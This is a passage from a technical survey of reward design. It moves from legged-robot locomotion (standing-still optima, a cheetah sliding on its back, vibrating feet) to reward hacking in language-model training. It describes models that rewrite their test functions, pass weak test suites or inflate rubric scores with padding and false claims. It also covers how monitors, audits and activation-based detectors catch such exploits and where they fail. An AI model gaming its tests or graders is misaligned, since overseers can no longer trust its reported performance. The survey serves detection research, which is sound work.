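Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion*, survey the field and find no general rules for writing these rewards. Engineers usually add up several terms, tune the weights by hand, and pass tracking errors through an exponential function to keep the reward bounded. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, print a typical example with 15 terms. Six of them show the pattern:

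$$r = e^{-\lVert v^* - v\rVert} + 0.5\,e^{-|\omega^* - \omega|} + \sum_{\text{feet}} t_{\text{air}} - 10^{-5}\lVert\tau\rVert - 0.01\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert - 0.5\,[\text{fall}].$$

The first two terms reward the robot for matching a commanded velocity $v^*$ and turning rate $\omega^*$. The third rewards long strides through the time $t_{\text{air}}$ that each foot spends off the ground. The penalties are for motor torque $\tau$ (a proxy for energy), abrupt changes in action, and falling. The fall penalty is smaller than the reward for a single time step of good tracking. Falling reduces the robot's total reward mainly by ending the episode, since the robot then misses all the reward it would have received afterwards.

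### What standing still earns

Take the tracking term alone, in the common form $e^{-(v - v^*)^2/0.25}$, and an episode of 1,000 time steps. (That is 20 seconds in the set-up of Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*.)

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Steps before the episode ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still, command 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 1,000 | 368 |
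| Beginner who walks, then falls | 0.80 | 300 | 240 |
| Competent walker | 0.85 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Standing still, command 1 m/s | 0.018 | 1,000 | 18 |

At 0.5 m/s, the beginner has to stay up for 460 steps before walking earns more reward than standing. Standing is a local optimum if every small change towards walking loses more reward through falls than it gains through speed. Creeping forward at 0.1 m/s earns 0.53 per step, so if the risk of falling is the same at every step, creeping beats standing unless the robot falls in more than about 54 percent of episodes. A robot that can creep safely can therefore improve on standing, though it may never progress beyond a shuffle.

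At 1 m/s, standing earns so little that the beginner overtakes it after 23 steps. Reaching the beginner's level is hard, though, because speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds only 0.02 per step, compared with 0.16 at the lower command, and a modest energy penalty can cancel that gain. A wider exponential gives more guidance but also increases the reward for standing. With $e^{-|v^* - v|}$, the term in the longer reward above, the same speed-up adds 0.04 per step, but standing earns 0.37. Mixing commands doesn't help much either. If they are spread evenly from −1 to 1 m/s, standing earns an average of 441 under the first formula, because many of the commands are close to zero.

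These totals leave out the discount factor, which changes the answer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing is worth about 37 and the beginner about 76, and a beginner needs to stay up for only 61 steps to earn more than standing. With $\gamma = 0.999$, standing is again worth more, at 233 to 207. A designer should therefore calculate these values with the discount factor that training will use, not rely on the undiscounted totals that training logs often show.

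A larger fall penalty makes standing even more attractive. Raising it by 100 cuts the beginner's undiscounted total to 140, and the beginner must then stay up for 585 steps instead of 460. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) reports that penalties for effort and falling created apparent local optima at the start of training, including staying at the origin and diving forward slowly. If the fall penalty is too small, a walking robot whose other penalties outweigh its tracking reward can earn more reward by falling over early, like the language models that learned to drown in Island Navigation.

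Sometimes a robot that steps in place just needs more training. In *Learning Spring Mass Locomotion*, Green, Godse and colleagues (2021) trained the two-legged robot Cassie in simulation to follow walking motions at speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. After about 25 million time steps, the policy had learned to step in place. By about 175 million, it could follow all the motions, and the real robot later walked at up to 1.2 m/s using this policy. Up to 40 percent of the maximum reward was for foot orientation, a straight course and smooth actions, and a robot can get most of that while stepping in place. The policy was still undertrained at 25 million time steps, so stopping there to rewrite the reward would have been a mistake.

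### The cheetah that ran on its back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a training run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and earns reward for its forward velocity. The robot ended up sliding on its back.

Irpan's best guess is that the policy first found through random exploration that falling forward earned more reward than standing, so it learned to fall forward every time. It then found that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was backflipping consistently, learning to move while lying down was easier than learning to get up and run. Each change raised the reward, which did not depend on posture.

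*When to Ask for Help* (2022) labels the flipped position irreversible in its version of the task, where the robot has to request a reset, because getting up is so hard. Irpan uses "reward hacking" only for solutions that earn more than the intended one, and thinks poor local optima are much more common. If upright running would have earned more, as Irpan assumes, the cheetah's policy was trapped in a poor local optimum.

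Now that researchers know about this gait, they can rule it out directly. In *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), the HalfCheetah objective rewards forward speed and subtracts penalties for flipping, for letting the torso drop below a set height, and for effort.

One upright run doesn't show that a reward is safe, because results on HalfCheetah vary a lot by chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the same algorithm on it ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). They measured scores rather than gaits, but a gait that depends on which movement the policy finds first should vary at least as much.

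*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) argued that varied terrain could replace careful reward design. With a simple reward for forward progress, simulated bodies learned to run, jump and crouch to get past obstacles, but the humanoid flailed its arms as it ran. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* calls this a probable local optimum and reports similar behaviour in another simulated robot. The judgement about the humanoid is based on watching the video, and a reward for forward progress does not discourage flailing unless it slows the robot down.

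### Vibrating feet, short steps and idle legs

Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree A1, a dog-sized robot, with three alternative rewards. The first contained only the velocity-tracking terms, the second was the full hand-designed reward, and the third replaced the hand-designed terms with a score for moving like a real dog. They measured the robot's speed and its cost of transport, which is the mechanical power it uses divided by its weight and speed.

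| Training reward | Speed at a command of 0.4 m/s | Speed at 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| Hand-designed | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Dog-like motion | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

When the reward measured only how accurately the robot tracked commands, the robot moved by vibrating its feet against the ground. This motion exploited inaccuracies in the simulator's physics and was too violent to try on a real robot, but it tracked the fastest command more accurately than either of the other gaits.

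The designer can correct the simulator as well as the reward. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, trained Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to walk while using its arm or a leg to handle objects. They ran an early policy on the real robot, used the recordings to correct the simulated torque limits of the knees, and continued training. The resulting policy could balance on three legs for over ten minutes without adjusting its stance, while a version without the correction had to keep moving to stay balanced. This method requires time on a real robot, running a policy that learned from inaccurate physics.

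Short, shuffling steps have a different cause. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, explain that a velocity-tracking reward penalises any variation in the body's speed. Each stride speeds the body up and slows it down a little, and taking many small steps keeps this variation low. Designers add the air-time term to counter this. It is safer to give that reward when the foot lands, because a robot rewarded for as long as a foot stayed up could collect the reward indefinitely by holding one leg in the air.

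A robot with more legs than it needs can also leave some of them idle. Li and colleagues trained a simulated six-legged robot to track velocity commands on rough terrain, with penalties for instability, effort and collisions. On stairs with 20 cm steps, two of its legs barely touched the ground while the other four stayed in contact for long periods. The robot followed its commands, but its body hung low and its joint torques fluctuated. The reward did not specify how many legs to use, and moving two fewer legs probably also reduced the effort penalties.

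### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

Rudin and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to shuffle by giving the robot a place to reach instead of a speed to hold. Each episode lasts 6 seconds, and the task reward comes only in the last second:

$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{T_r}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - x^*\rVert^2},$$

where $x$ is the robot's position, $x^*$ is the target and $T_r$ is the length of the reward period. The robot can slow down before a jump or walk around an obstacle without losing any task reward. Standing still earns little. With targets spread evenly between 1 and 5 metres away, a robot that never moves collects about 15 percent of the maximum on average.

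The gains in simulation were large. The table shows the hardest terrain each policy crossed at least 95 percent of the time. The middle column is for a policy that received the position reward throughout the episode.

| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Position, rewarded throughout | Position, rewarded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
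| Gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The policy no longer needed an air-time reward to take proper steps, and it used less energy than the velocity-tracking policy at low speeds. On the real four-legged robot ANYmal, the policy climbed stairs, jumped a 0.6 m gap and got onto a 0.55 m box, although the box required a motion-capture system to locate the robot.

The new reward could also be exploited. If the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. That works in simulation, where the episode then ends, but a real robot would crash. The policy also learned to wait and then sprint, because walking incurs penalties and discounting makes later penalties smaller. At $\gamma = 0.99$, delaying a penalty by 100 time steps cuts it to 37 percent of its value. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for moving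 slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target. A robot moving at 0.11 m/s would avoid this penalty, though they don't report that any did.

Rudin and colleagues didn't manage to remove another habit. The trained robot walked in only one direction relative to its own body, and turned round instead of walking backwards or sideways. The direction varied randomly between training runs but was fixed within each one. They attribute this to "a very attractive local minimum". A plausible explanation is that training reinforces what the policy already does well, so once it can walk in one direction, turning is easier than learning a second gait. Since the robot reaches its targets anyway, extra training has little to correct. The habit becomes a nuisance when someone wants the robot to go back and forth.

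A reward that comes only at the end also makes training less reliable. Such a reward is harder for the value function to predict, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. Rudin and colleagues made training more stable by shortening the episodes and doubling the number of steps each robot took between updates, but they still list instability as a drawback.

### Making the task harder in stages

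Penalties for effort and jerky movement reduce a beginner's reward more than that of a robot standing still. Suppose the beginner in the earlier example stays upright for 600 steps when commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s. It earns a total reward of 480, compared with 368 for standing still. If penalties subtract 0.3 per step, its total falls to 300, and standing still again earns more.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this by starting the weights on such penalties at zero and raising them steadily over the first 10,000 training steps. In their reward, perfect tracking of speed and turning earns 10.5, while tilting the body 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) from its commanded angle costs 10.8. A clumsy policy can therefore have a negative reward at every step even before the other penalties apply, and touching the ground with its body would stop the losses by ending the episode. Zhu and colleagues don't report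 that the robot learned to do this.

The risk of a schedule is that the policy learns a vibrating gait while the penalties are low. That gait may be well established by the time the penalties reach full strength, and the policy then has to unlearn it. Zhu and colleagues ran tests without the motor correction and without their gait reward, but not without the schedule, so its contribution is unknown.

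Rudin and colleagues start training with a temporary bonus for any movement towards the target, then remove it once the task reward reaches half its maximum. The bonus gets the robot moving, but a permanent one would reward the robot for heading straight at obstacles that it should walk around.

Terrain can also get harder as the robot improves. Li and colleagues used six types of terrain with ten levels of difficulty each, and moved a robot up a level when it earned a high velocity-tracking reward. This method also promotes a robot that games the tracking reward. Rudin and colleagues instead promoted a robot for finishing within half a metre of its target, which is closer to what they wanted. Hard terrain does not guarantee a sensible gait, although Heess and colleagues had hoped it would. Li and colleagues' robot left two legs idle after training on stairs, slopes and waves.

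The commands can also follow a schedule. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) trained one policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid to stand, walk and run. They began with walking at up to 2 m/s, added standing in the second phase, and then raised the speed to 4 m/s for running. This order seems sensible because standing can earn a lot of reward, and the policy can already walk by the time standing becomes a goal. They also switched reward terms on and off to suit the commanded gait, so a reward for stillness never applied when the robot was supposed to walk.

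The policy stood, walked and stopped on the real robot without further training, but it achieved a running gait only in simulation. The paper doesn't compare the full method with versions that lack the schedule or the switching, so we can't tell which of them helped.

### Prescribing the gait

If the reward allows strange gaits, the designer can specify a normal one. For four-legged walking, Zhu and colleagues penalise the robot when diagonally opposite feet spend different times on the ground or in the air, and when one foot's time on the ground differs from its neighbour's time in the air. The penalty applies only when the robot is commanded to walk. As written, it also discourages standing still, because each foot's contact time keeps growing while its neighbour's air time stays at zero.

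Without this term, the robot bounced on all its feet at once and repeatedly fell during a test where it had to trace shapes with its arm and one raised leg. The full system succeeded in 78.9 percent of attempts across 12 real-world tasks, such as carrying a large ball and opening a pedal bin.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result on stairs. With basic rewards, a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, climbed 20 cm steps in 40 percent of attempts. Adding explicit gait terms cut that to zero, and in simulation the six-legged robot barely progressed to harder terrain. They conclude that the gait terms constrained movement too tightly for the robot to explore.

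Differences between the rewards help reconcile the two results. Zhu and colleagues' term compares the feet with one another, so the robot can change its rhythm as long as the feet stay coordinated. Li and colleagues' terms specify when each foot should be down, where it should land and how high it should swing. As printed, their two timing terms can give a six-legged robot up to 24 for keeping three feet down and three up in the right rhythm, compared with 1.8 for perfect velocity tracking. A robot could get most of that timing reward by marching on the spot, and would risk losing it whenever a foot hit a stair early. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a rigid, heavily weighted gait reward on rough ground, but weaker evidence against gait terms in general.

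### Learning the style from examples

A motion prior replaces hand-written gait terms with a comparison to recorded movement. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd that was pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, and adapted it to the A1's body. They then trained a second network, the discriminator $D$, to tell the dog's movements from the robot's. It looks at pairs of successive states $(s, s')$ and learns to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot by minimising

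$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dog}}\big[(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[(D(s,s') + 1)^2\big],$$

plus a term that keeps training stable. The robot earns a style reward for movements that the discriminator takes for the dog's:

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big].$$

A discriminator output of 1 earns the full style reward, and an output of −1 earns none. The total reward is $0.35\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.65\,r_{\text{style}}$, where the task reward is for tracking commands. The policy and discriminator train at the same time, so if the policy finds an unnatural movement that the discriminator accepts, the discriminator gets new examples of it to learn from and can adapt, unlike a fixed penalty.

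The method also helps with exploration. Training episodes start at random moments in the dog's recorded movement, so the robot often begins mid-stride and the policy trains on walking states it might never have reached from a standing start. Green and colleagues likewise started Cassie at random points in a walking cycle. Neither paper tests how much random starts contribute on their own.

On the real A1, the trained robot paced at 1 m/s and switched to a canter at 2 m/s. It was the most efficient of the three versions in simulation, but it ran 4 to 10 percent slower than commanded at all four test speeds, probably because nearly two-thirds of its reward was for style. A robot could also score well on style by turning in place, as a dog does in the recordings, so only the task reward would push it to move forward.

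A designer also needs recordings that suit the robot. Peng and colleagues note that humanoid robots differ from people in limb proportions, joint limits and weight distribution, and that motion data doesn't cover every situation the robot will meet. Green and colleagues avoided motion capture by computing their reference motions from a simplified physical model. That worked for Cassie, but 70 percent of the reward was for following those motions, and they acknowledge that this severely restricts what the policy can learn.

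Li and colleagues used the robot's own movements. They first trained it on flat ground with explicit gait terms, which work well there, and recorded 9.6 seconds of the result. They then dropped the gait terms and used the recording as the reference for a motion prior on rough terrain. These are the success rates for the real Go1 on stairs:

| Step height | Basic rewards | With gait terms | With a motion prior from its own gait |
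|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| 15 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages come from only five sets of trials, but the gap is too wide for chance alone to explain. The method needs an extra stage of training and a flat-ground gait worth copying. When Li and colleagues weighted the motion prior very heavily in simulation, the six-legged robot was slower to master difficult terrain, presumably because climbing stairs requires movements that a robot never makes on flat ground.

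## Measuring the intended behaviour separately from the reward

Anyone who watches a video of a robot sliding on its back can see that it isn't running. Exploits in language models are harder to spot, because a program that passes weak tests can look much like one that works, and a training run produces far more responses than anyone can read. Moya and colleagues prove that the run's own data can't be guaranteed to reveal an exploit, however much of the run the engineer records.

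### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose an engineer logs every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. The proof compares two versions of the same run, one in which every accepted response is correct and another in which some are exploits. Both start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, so they sample the same prompt and response. The verifier is also the same, so it returns the same reward and training makes the same update. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two logs are identical.

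A monitor that uses only the log must therefore raise the alarm in both versions or in neither. If the monitor makes random choices, its chance of detecting exploits when they exist equals its chance of a false alarm when they don't, however long the log is.

Knowing that some exploits exist does not help either. Let $R$ be 1 for a response that the verifier accepts, and let $c_1$ be 1 for a response that is correct. Setting $c_2 = R - c_1$ swaps the labels of all accepted responses, so exploits become correct and correct responses become exploits. The log is the same under both labellings. Any label the monitor gives an accepted response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its error rate on accepted responses is at least 50 percent under one of them.

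The same swap limits any attempt to steer training using the log. An update that makes exploits rarer without making correct responses rarer under $c_1$ makes correct responses rarer without making exploits rarer under $c_2$. This limit applies to the usual KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and its reference, and to penalties on the size of the reward gradient. Moya and colleagues tried the gradient penalty on a small simulated problem and scored the same run under both labellings. With no penalty, every recorded update had the desired effect under one labelling and none did under the other. With the strongest penalty, none did under the first labelling and fewer than a quarter did under the second. Such penalties can still help on a particular task, but the log can't show whether they have.

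The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed and that neither training nor the monitor has any other information about correctness. It also assumes that every labelling consistent with the verifier remains possible, which is where most practical detectors escape it. On that assumption, a program that replaces the tests with a print statement might be a correct solution to a sorting problem. Any programmer knows that it isn't, and this knowledge rules out the labellings in which it is. (Allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses only adds more possible labellings.)

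This kind of outside knowledge can work well even when the monitor has only the log. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in a grading model, such as a bonus of 0.5 for responses that praise themselves. The trained model learned the corresponding exploit in six of eight runs. They then gave an AI agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores from each run, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early responses with late ones and had tools to check for common signs of grader bias.

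The best version of the agent found the exploit in all six runs. In five, it placed the start within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth, where the exploit emerged gradually, it was 82 steps late. Two monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained an exploit, so these results don't measure false alarms. The planted weaknesses were also of kinds researchers already knew to look for.

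### A measurement that training never uses

In coding, the simplest second measurement is a more complete set of tests that never contributes to the reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. The pass rate on the training tests climbed to 0.86, which by itself would have made the final policy look like the best one. On the complete suite, the pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

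The complete suite works as a check only while it stays out of the reward, since training would otherwise reinforce whatever it misses.

The second measurement also has to avoid the first one's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained with the self-praise bonus on two outside benchmarks. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, its score fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, its score rose from 10.3 to 10.5, while a model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. A designer relying on Arena-Hard would have preferred the exploiting model to both the untrained model and the one trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favours some of the features that the exploit adds.

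### How many responses to audit

An audit checks a response against the intended objective, using a source more reliable than the reward. If the hacked share is $q$, the chance that $n$ random audits of accepted responses include at least one exploit is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

For a 95 percent chance, the designer needs $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-q)$, which is roughly $3/q$ when $q$ is small. The right-hand column is for an auditor that recognises only half of the exploits it examines, which has the same effect as halving $q$.

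| Hacked share | Audits with a perfect auditor | Audits if the auditor misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Finding no exploits in 59 audits is good evidence that the hacked share is below 5 percent, but little evidence about whether it is 1 percent. This matters because an exploit can stay near 1 percent for a long time before it spreads. If the verifier accepts only half of all rollouts, a designer who samples from all of them needs twice as many audits.

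Finding an exploit takes far fewer audits than measuring how common it is. At a true share of 5 percent, 59 audits give an estimate with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish slow growth from a stable share. Narrowing the 95 percent interval to plus or minus 1 point takes about 1,825 audits. A designer with a limited budget can audit a small sample at every checkpoint and a larger one only after finding an exploit.

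These numbers assume that the audits are independent and random. The responses that GRPO samples for one prompt tend to be alike, so it is better to audit one response from each of many prompts. Suppose all accepted responses on 5 percent of prompts use an exploit, and the verifier accepts responses to every prompt equally often. Auditing 59 responses from 59 prompts will probably find the exploit, but auditing 59 responses from only four prompts will miss it 81 percent of the time.

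Biased sampling causes a similar problem. If the auditor checks mainly short, easy problems, where the hacked share is 1 percent instead of 5, the chance that 59 audits find at least one exploit drops from 95 to 45 percent. The responses that the auditor never samples could all be exploits without affecting the result.

Deliberately biasing which responses are audited is useful if the designer knows each response's probability of being audited and corrects for it. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 accepted responses as suspicious. The auditor checks all 100 and a random 5 percent of the rest, and finds 20 exploits among the flagged responses and one among the others. That one counts as 20, because each unflagged response had a one-in-20 chance of being audited, so the estimated share of exploits is $(20 + 20)/1{,}000$, or 4 percent. Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate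 how a change in the policy's parameters would affect the probability of exploits, and they warn that small audit probabilities make such estimates noisy. In this example, finding one more or one fewer exploit among the unflagged responses would move the estimate by 2 percentage points.

An auditor can also mistake correct responses for exploits. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, 59 audits of a completely honest policy will produce at least one supposed exploit 70 percent of the time. The designer then has to compare rates instead of reacting to a single find. If the auditor catches a fraction $s$ of exploits, wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of correct responses, and flags a fraction $a$ overall, the estimated share is

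$$\hat q = \frac{a - f}{s - f}.$$

For example, it is 3.8 percent when $s = 0.8$, $f = 0.02$ and $a = 0.05$. To measure $s$ and $f$, the designer needs a set of responses whose labels they trust, and both rates can change as the policy starts to produce different kinds of exploit. The correction fails if the auditor always misses a particular exploit, and neither more audits nor more verdicts from the verifier would reveal it.

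### A weak grader and a stronger panel

Open questions in medicine or science have no complete test suite to hold back, and expert audits are slow. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested a faster substitute at the data company Scale AI. Each training prompt came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A grading model decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight.

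One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in medicine and in science. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria in medicine and 76 percent in science. The strong verifier agreed on 92 percent in both.

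Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint, and calculated how much of that new credit all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If a policy gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects the credit for criteria with a total weight of 13, the rate is 65 percent.

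| Run | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies didn't solve the problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine with the weak verifier, also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, although they earned more reward from the panel.

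The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level, because a noisy verifier will grade borderline criteria differently from one checkpoint to the next. Some of those changes count as new credit even if the policy has learned nothing. The rate can also rise because genuine progress slows, which makes the same amount of false credit a larger share of the total. But in medicine with the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward stopped improving. The panel's reward went from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450.

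Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 judgements, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The unanimous panel scored 80.5, the strong verifier 80.2 and the weak verifier 76.3. By this measure, the panel is barely more accurate than the strong verifier, so part of the 15 to 21 percent may be the panel's own mistakes. The comparison with the weak verifier is more convincing. The four-point gap on ordinary responses looks small next to the effect on training, where the weak verifier gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one.

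The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required conditions. In 35 percent, the verifier credited something the response only implied, and in 29 percent it accepted a related but different claim. These proportions hardly changed during training or between verifiers, so an auditor could usefully focus on criteria with several parts.

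HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides a check outside the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues ran 1,000 of its examples at regular intervals, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

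With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained. (The paper reports a quarter, but its scores give 19 percent.) The final policy was still much better than the untrained model. With the strong verifier, the score levelled off near its peak. Each configuration had only one training run, so we don't know how much the timing of the peak would vary by chance.

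### Finding the peak without a panel

Running three large models on every criterion at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside grader, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy answers a question with how it would answer if it were given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the same policy would be to write those responses with the rubric and without it:

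$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.1 means that each token is typically about 10 percent less likely without the rubric, and a value near zero means that the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric in front of it.

This is a sensible target because the models were already good at following a rubric they could see. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score that training with the weak verifier achieved without the rubric. The score with the rubric also stayed high throughout training, so a falling target doesn't explain any narrowing of the gap.

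In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both improve for most of a run are usually strongly correlated, so the turning points are a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. Across the three policy sizes with the weak verifier in medicine, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 percent in panel reward, while choosing it by training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 percent.

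Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. In medicine, responses grew 4.1 times longer with the weak verifier and 2.8 times longer with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weak verifier. Still, the target is whatever the policy writes when it follows the rubric, so the gap can't show that the rubric itself steers the policy in the wrong direction.

### What the rubric leaves out

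Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run with the strong verifier. They asked the panel to compare the final policy's responses with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the final policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The graders also scored particular qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

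| Quality | Untrained model | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The structure of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90 percent of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors and other faults. A policy can therefore gain reward by adding material, as long as enough of it matches the rubric. Responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims. They included more of the required content, up from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while their score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

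The graders' preferences could account for part of the reversal, since they were instructed to penalise padding and count false claims. But a decline of 0.85 in the factual correctness of medical answers is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall score fell by only 0.24 and the rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to avoiding faults. This fits the explanation, although nobody has yet tested it by retraining with reweighted rubrics.

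A better verifier reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, as judged by GPT-5.4 alone. Auditing responses against the training rubric would miss the remaining decline, so at least some audits should assess overall quality without the rubric.

### Detecting shortcuts from internal activations

A detector can also use the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network as it processes text. Wu and Tang do this in *From Rebound to Remedy* with what they call a shortcut direction. Unlike the contrastive-belief test, it doesn't require fine-tuning copies of the model. The procedure has four steps:

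1. Write pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible except that one describes taking a shortcut. In one pair, a worker paid by the number of closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem.
2. Run both sentences through the model and record the activations at the last token, from layers between 60 and 75 percent of the way through the network.
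3. Subtract the activations for the honest sentence from those for the shortcut sentence, and average over all pairs: $d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$.
4. Score a rollout by projecting its activations onto this direction, $s = h \cdot d$. A higher score means that they look more like those for the shortcut sentences.

Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, and used 60 pairs to find the direction. It ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs. They then applied it to the coding runs in which models learned to rewrite their tests. The score separated exploits from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, little better than guessing, so the detector wasn't just responding to the way the code was written. Directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated also tracked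 the exploit less closely.

The direction contains the kind of outside information that Moya and colleagues' proof requires, because people chose which sentences describe a shortcut. It also barely changed during training. When Wu and Tang extracted it again from the trained models, its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction.

A score with an AUC of 0.97 can still produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose the scores of exploits and other rollouts follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of the other rollouts would then catch about 85 percent of exploits. If 1 percent of rollouts are exploits, 1,000 rollouts produce about 50 false alarms and 8 correct ones. If half are exploits, 94 percent of the alarms are correct. Early in a run, while exploits are still rare, the score is therefore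 better for choosing which responses to audit than for deciding whether a particular response is an exploit.

The detection results come from two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and cover only one kind of exploit. That exploit, rewriting the test function, is unusually blatant. An answer that meets half of a rubric criterion may not look like a shortcut in the model's internals, especially if nothing indicates to the model that anything is missing.

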